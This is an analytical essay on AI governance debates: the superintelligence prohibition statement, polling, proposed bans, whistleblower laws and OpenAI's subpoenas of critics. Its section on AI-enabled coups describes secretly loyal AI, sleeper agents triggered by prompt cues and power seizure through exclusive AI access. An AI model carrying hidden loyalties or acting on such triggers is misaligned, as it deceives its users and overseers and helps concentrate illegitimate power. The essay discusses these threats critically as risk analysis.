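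The signatories were unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's account of the launch (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice both signed. So did the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, an AI adviser to the pope, Prince Harry and Meghan, and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

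FLI counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and reported almost 65,000 in its October newsletter. The Statement's page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. By June 2026, FLI's list of open letters showed 134,015. Anyone could sign online, so these totals are evidence of the campaign's reach, not of public opinion.

FLI published a public opinion poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. That total comprises 30% of respondents who said it should never be developed and about 34% who would allow it once developers had shown that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% were content for companies to develop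 it through normal business or as quickly as possible.

The wording may have influenced the answers. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would be able to "outmaneuver human organizations" and that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. They also read about enormous benefits. 67% thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. Opposition was stronger among people who knew more about what AI could already do (72%) than among those who knew least (49%), which counts against the idea that the result merely reflects ignorance.

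FLI's president, Max Tegmark, went further than the poll when he said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", so his 95% includes people who were unsure and roughly 11% who were happy with normal commercial development.

One objection to the Statement is that a ban would hold back useful AI. Russell replied that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. FLI also argues that tools for medicine or energy do not require superintelligence. FLI's argument works for narrow tools but is less convincing for general models, because companies improve them step by step without knowing exactly where superintelligence begins.

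The Statement is also vague about who would judge whether scientists agree, how much public support is enough, and which training runs would be illegal in the meantime. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz took it to rule out any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He thought it useful to make opposition widely known before anyone had settled on a policy. The vagueness probably made it easier for Bannon and Rice to sign the same text, but it also makes their signatures weak evidence of which law they would support.

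The Statement also does not explain how to stop a country that refuses to take part. Judging by titles and show notes, no podcast episode in 2025 was devoted to the Statement, so Docker did not examine such questions at length while it was news. He came closer in *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), released on 20 February 2026. Miotti founded ControlAI, a group that lobbies lawmakers about extinction risk. That June, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This is a good reason for a treaty among governments that believe the danger is real. But a government that expects to control superintelligence, and fears that a rival will build it first, may see its interest differently.

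### From the Statement to a bill

On 25 March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to halt the construction of data centres until Congress had passed an AI safety law. The bill cites the Statement and FLI's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence itself. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the proposal would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

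Someone could sign the Statement and reasonably oppose the bill, because the bill's ban is permanent, whereas the Statement's would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. The bill also defines superintelligence much more broadly than FLI does, including AI that merely matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That definition would cover AGI and perhaps some models already on sale.

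Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. But Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. By early December it had not become law.

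Even if it passed, an American law could not stop a laboratory in another country. World leaders at the United Nations also called for restraint that September. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

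## Who would hold power in a world run on AI

Some guests feared that if engineers learn to control very capable AI, a small group could use it to free itself from everyone else's control. Others thought people might lose their influence even without such a group, because nobody would need their work.

### AI-enabled coups

In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described what he calls AI-enabled coups, in which a few powerful people use AI to seize illegitimate power. Coups have always needed cooperation. The plotters had to win over part of the army and persuade senior officers elsewhere not to resist. Afterwards they needed officials to run the country and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people could refuse, which is why even dictators share some power.

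A leader still depends on soldiers and officials if AI only assists them. Davidson thinks this dependence ends when AI and robots can replace them completely. Robots could follow an order that human troops would refuse, and if the population went on strike, machines could do its work. He gave the example of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, which met resistance when it tried to fire civil servants. A president with loyal AI that could do their jobs would find such cuts much easier.

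Davidson describes three routes to a coup. The simplest relies on AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president might argue that a robot army should obey the commander-in-chief, and use a crisis to push the idea through. Davidson thinks this would violate the principles of the US Constitution, but he is not sure it would be illegal, since nobody wrote the law with robot armies in mind. Loyal AI could also spread slowly through the civil service. He compares this to Hungary and Venezuela, where elected leaders removed the checks on their power one at a time.

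An AI could also be secretly loyal to someone, such as the head of the company that built it. It would appear to obey the law and its official users, but side with that person at a decisive moment. Researchers have already made crude versions called sleeper agents, which behave normally until they meet a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt. These do not worry Davidson much, because an army that suspected a trigger phrase could paraphrase every instruction before the AI received it. He is more concerned about a future system that could judge for itself when to act, as a human spy does.

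Open and secret loyalty are dangerous only if governments hand important work to AI, but exclusive access to far stronger AI could be dangerous before that. If one project got well ahead of the rest, a few people inside it might divert 1% of its computing power to working out how to gain control. Davidson expects the gap between projects to grow, because spending on AI development roughly triples every year and few companies can keep up. An intelligence explosion could also turn a three-month lead into a very large one. A single national project, which some people favour for safety reasons, could widen the gap too.

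Competition between AI companies would make secret loyalty and exclusive access harder to achieve, since rivals would have similar technology and might detect a plot. It would do little about openly loyal AI, because a government could still choose a system that obeys its leader.

### How likely is a coup?

According to the transcript published by The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at "10% or something" over 30 years. Without AI, he would put the risk at around 2%. He gave no figure for the next five years, but did not rule out a coup in that period.

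These numbers are his judgement, not a model's output. He said the risk is high because AI is improving quickly, American AI companies face little regulation, and other institutions are struggling to constrain the president. But these reasons would support an estimate of 3% or 30% about as well as one of 10%. Past coups are also a poor guide, because no country has ever had an army that could not refuse orders.

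If the extra eight percentage points came entirely from AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and such AI had a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, its arrival would have to raise the risk by 16 points. How high that seems depends on whether one expects Congress, the courts and the armed forces to block such systems or to give way in a crisis. This is only a rough check on the estimate, because Davidson also thinks weaker AI could help a would-be autocrat, for example through surveillance.

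### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Exclusive access might also let one country dominate the others. Davidson notes that the United States produces about 25% of world output, and that about half of world output is paid in wages. If American companies owned the AI that replaced workers everywhere, they would receive the wages those workers now earn. Wages outside the United States are about 37.5% of world output, so the American share would rise to about 62.5%.

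Davidson acknowledged that China is ahead in robots, so American companies might replace only mental work. He estimated that pay for such work makes up 30% to 50% of world output. At 30%, the American share of world output would be 47.5%. Both calculations also assume that companies could charge as much for AI as people now earn for the same work. If several companies sold equally good AI, competition would push the price down, and customers in other countries would keep much of the gain.

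Davidson expects the leading country to pull further ahead after that, because economic growth has sped up over the long run. The world economy took about 1,000 years to double some 10,000 years ago, about 300 years around 1400, and about 30 years recently. He thinks AI could make growth accelerate again, and that a larger economy would be further along in this process and so would grow faster. In his example, the American economy starts at ten times the size of Britain's and doubles every 10 years, while Britain's doubles every 20. After 20 years, the American economy would be twenty times the size of Britain's.

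If the United States kept smarter-than-human AI to itself, Davidson thought it could well reach more than 90% of world output. This estimate depends mostly on that condition, because his historical figures are for the whole world, and poorer countries have often grown faster than rich ones by adopting their technology. He thought a single company would find it much harder to outgrow the world, since governments and rivals would probably push back.

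### Davidson's remedies

Davidson wants governments and companies to agree on rules before they hand over important work to AI. Government AI should follow the law and not serve anyone's partisan interests. Different people should command different groups of military robots, so that no one person controls them all. AI companies should secure their training process against tampering, including by their own chief executives. Nobody should be able to use a model with all its safeguards removed.

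He also wants Congress and the courts to know how companies and the executive branch use dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design. He thinks outside evaluators should have access to the strongest models, because people working with weaker AI might miss what a stronger system can do.

Docker asked why someone planning a coup would not remove these safeguards. Davidson replied that he did not think anyone was planning one, and that people usually want a little more influence to get something done, then a little more. Safeguards that do not interfere with ordinary work might therefore survive, and colleagues who understood their purpose would notice if someone tried to remove them. This answer works well for a chief executive who gradually gains too much power, but less well for a president who already wants it and can dismiss officials who object.

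Elections may not help in time, since the danger could, in Davidson's view, appear and be settled one way or the other within a single four-year term. If society gets through that period, he expects coups to become less likely than they are today, because AI officials that follow the law and report abuses would be harder to intimidate than human ones.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago, who wrote the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* with Rudolf Laine, worries that people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, he argued that states and companies invest in people largely because people's work pays for it. If AI produced the income instead, they would have less reason to invest in people and more reason to invest in AI. The series takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of governments that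 depend on oil income to neglect their citizens.

Drago thinks political power depends on economic power. English lords could win concessions from the king because they had wealth of their own. American workers won better treatment for the old around the time of the New Deal, partly through unrest. Workers nobody needed could still protest, but their strikes would no longer do much damage. Government revenue would also fall, since about half of American federal tax revenue comes from income tax. Congress could tax AI companies more heavily, but Drago expects them to have the money to resist.

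Docker pointed out that pensioners produce little and society still protects them. Drago answered that they worked for decades first, and that the system protecting them is built on work. This only partly answers the objection, because many countries also support disabled people who have never had a job. But those people live among taxpayers and voters who care about them and whose work the state still needs.

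Some oil states have escaped the curse. Norway had an honest and capable civil service before it found oil, and it put the revenue into a national fund. In Oman, a credible threat of revolution pushed the rulers to share the money. Saudi Arabia has begun to relax its restrictions on women while trying to make its economy less dependent on oil. Drago does not find these cases very reassuring. Norway still needed its people for the rest of its economy, and a government with automated surveillance and policing might not fear a revolution.

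The comparison has another weakness. Some countries may have developed little besides oil because they were badly governed, so oil may not be the whole cause of their problems. Norway's success suggests that institutions can matter more than the source of a state's income. That would be good news for established democracies, although Drago doubts that American institutions are strong enough. He also accepts that people sometimes defy incentives. George Washington gave up power he could have kept, and British voters chose Brexit despite the economic arguments against it.

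Drago's main remedy is to spread AI widely. He favours open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and tools that make people more productive without giving their employers the knowledge needed to replace them. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building such tools, so he has a commercial interest in this remedy. He opposes letting one closely monitored project build superintelligence, because whoever controlled it could become a "de facto dictator".

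Docker objected that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is public. Drago hoped developers could make such models resistant to tampering. He cited research in which leaving biological information out of a model's training data made it harder to add dangerous knowledge later. But he admitted that society would depend on how fast it could build defences.

### Gradual disempowerment

David Duvenaud goes further than Drago. His subject is gradual disempowerment, which the Future of Life Institute described as how people could lose economic and political leverage without a sudden takeover. It covers property, culture and the state as well as work.

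A universal basic income could replace the wages of people who lose their jobs, but they would then depend on whoever paid it. Owning shares in AI companies would also carry a risk, because property is only worth something while courts and police enforce the owner's rights, and Duvenaud thinks those rights could erode. A government that relied on AI companies for its income and security might have little reason to defend small shareholders against them.

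Culture could change in a similar way. People now make most of the stories, arguments and jokes that other people hear. If AI made most of them, the ideas that spread might be those that help the economy grow, whether or not they are good for people. Duvenaud thinks aligning AI with humanity could even become unpopular, for example if many people came to see AI systems as friends with interests of their own.

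States have had to pay attention to their citizens because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that could get money, defence and administration from machines might keep holding elections whose results mattered less and less. Each change could make the next one easier, because people with less income have less political influence and are then less able to protect their income.

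One objection is that people could tell their AI systems to look after them, and if the systems were aligned, voters and owners would keep their position. The usual reply is that a country that spent heavily on its people would fall behind one that spent everything on growth. But the spending needed might be modest. If an economy grew 30% a year, it would be almost 14 times as large after ten years, and matching everything its people consumed at the start would take at most about 7% of its output. The greater risk is that people would no longer be able to insist on that share.

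Davidson mainly blames people who want power and the institutions that fail to stop them, so he wants legal and technical checks on leaders. Drago told Docker that companies would replace their workers to save money, not as part of an evil plan, and he wants AI to be widely distributed. Duvenaud thinks the outcome could happen without anyone wanting it, and he discussed better forecasting and tools for coordination.

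These remedies can conflict. Spreading powerful AI widely would make exclusive access less likely, but it could also create more competitors, each under pressure to put growth before people. Coordination strong enough to relieve that pressure might need the kind of central authority Drago fears. Transparency is easier to combine with the other remedies, but people could see that they were losing influence and still be unable to stop it.

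William MacAskill argues in his essay series *Better Futures* that making the future better deserves as much priority as preventing catastrophe. He was concerned with decisions that become hard to reverse, and he and Docker discussed how early choices, such as the values developers give to AI or the rules for using space, could shape what happens for a very long time. Davidson's hope of building democratic norms firmly into AI raises the same concern. Davidson would let the public change those norms, but a majority could then vote to end democracy.

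### Whistleblowers

Other guests wanted more outside checks on AI companies now. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, said the need for funding had turned research labs into product businesses, and described the difficulties their safety teams faced. If commercial pressure can weaken a company's own checks, outsiders need another way to learn about problems.

Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens When Insiders Sound the Alarm on AI?* (2025), he discussed whistleblowing as a backstop for when other oversight fails. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company can take serious risks with AI without breaking any law. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* points to AI companies' alleged use of restrictive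 severance and nondisclosure agreements, which may deter staff from going to the government.

An employee thinking of speaking out has to judge how serious the danger is, how good the evidence is, whether the company would fix the problem if asked, and whom to tell. A regulator, for example, may be able to act on a security flaw that would help attackers if a newspaper printed it. Because confidentiality makes it hard to ask anyone for advice, Koch's organisation runs Third Opinion, an anonymous service that puts insiders in touch with independent experts. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* (2025), an earlier interview with Koch, also covers his campaign for AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Without those policies, outsiders cannot tell whether staff can rely on a company's promises.

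The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close part of the legal gap by forbidding employers to punish people for reporting AI violations or security vulnerabilities. Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. More than 20 organisations have supported it, but Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action since the bill was referred to committee.

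California has moved faster with Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally. As signed, its new protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a problem while working on something else might have to rely on older laws.

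### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Tyler Johnston's watchdog, the Midas Project, borrows tactics from animal rights campaigns against companies. In June 2025 it helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documents and reported concerns about OpenAI's leadership, governance and safety culture. OpenAI later served it with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents.

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI and received subpoenas. OpenAI sent all the subpoenas as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and was trying to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit business. The nonprofits called the demands too broad and saw them as intimidation.

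OpenAI disagreed. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that OpenAI needed to preserve evidence for the Musk case and that Encode, one of the nonprofits, had taken Musk's side. He said the company wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that it was normal for a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena.

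A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying its critics, but some of OpenAI's demands seem to have gone well beyond that. Encode's Nathan Calvin, whose account appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, said that OpenAI asked for all his private communications about Senate Bill 53 and that Musk was not involved with Encode. Johnston said OpenAI wanted the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers. This doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to silence anyone, but a small nonprofit may become more cautious if criticism can lead to large legal bills.

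FLI also received a subpoena, as The Verge reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. OpenAI had more reason to ask FLI about Musk than it had to ask some other recipients, because Musk gave FLI $10 million for research in 2015, though that gift was a decade old.

FLI therefore had a stake in the dispute when it released Johnston's interview in November 2025. The episode's title, *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, presents as fact a motive that OpenAI denied. The show notes do not mention FLI's own subpoena. Johnston's account is useful evidence of what OpenAI demanded, but the episode is not a neutral judgement of OpenAI's motive.

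OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that all but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board, which makes it harder for the foundation to act as an independent check. OpenAI's quarrel with Musk also continued, and in April it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

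Governments have since begun to demand documents from OpenAI itself. Moon (2026) reported in June that a coalition of states wanted information about the company's activities (*OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each for internal documents and marketing materials (International Business Times, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

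These investigations can force companies to hand over information that Johnston could only ask for. They fall far short of the continuous oversight that Davidson wants, since officials may learn of a problem only after it has caused harm. But he also wants several parts of government to watch AI companies, so that no president controls all the information. State attorneys general are useful for that because they do not answer to the White House.
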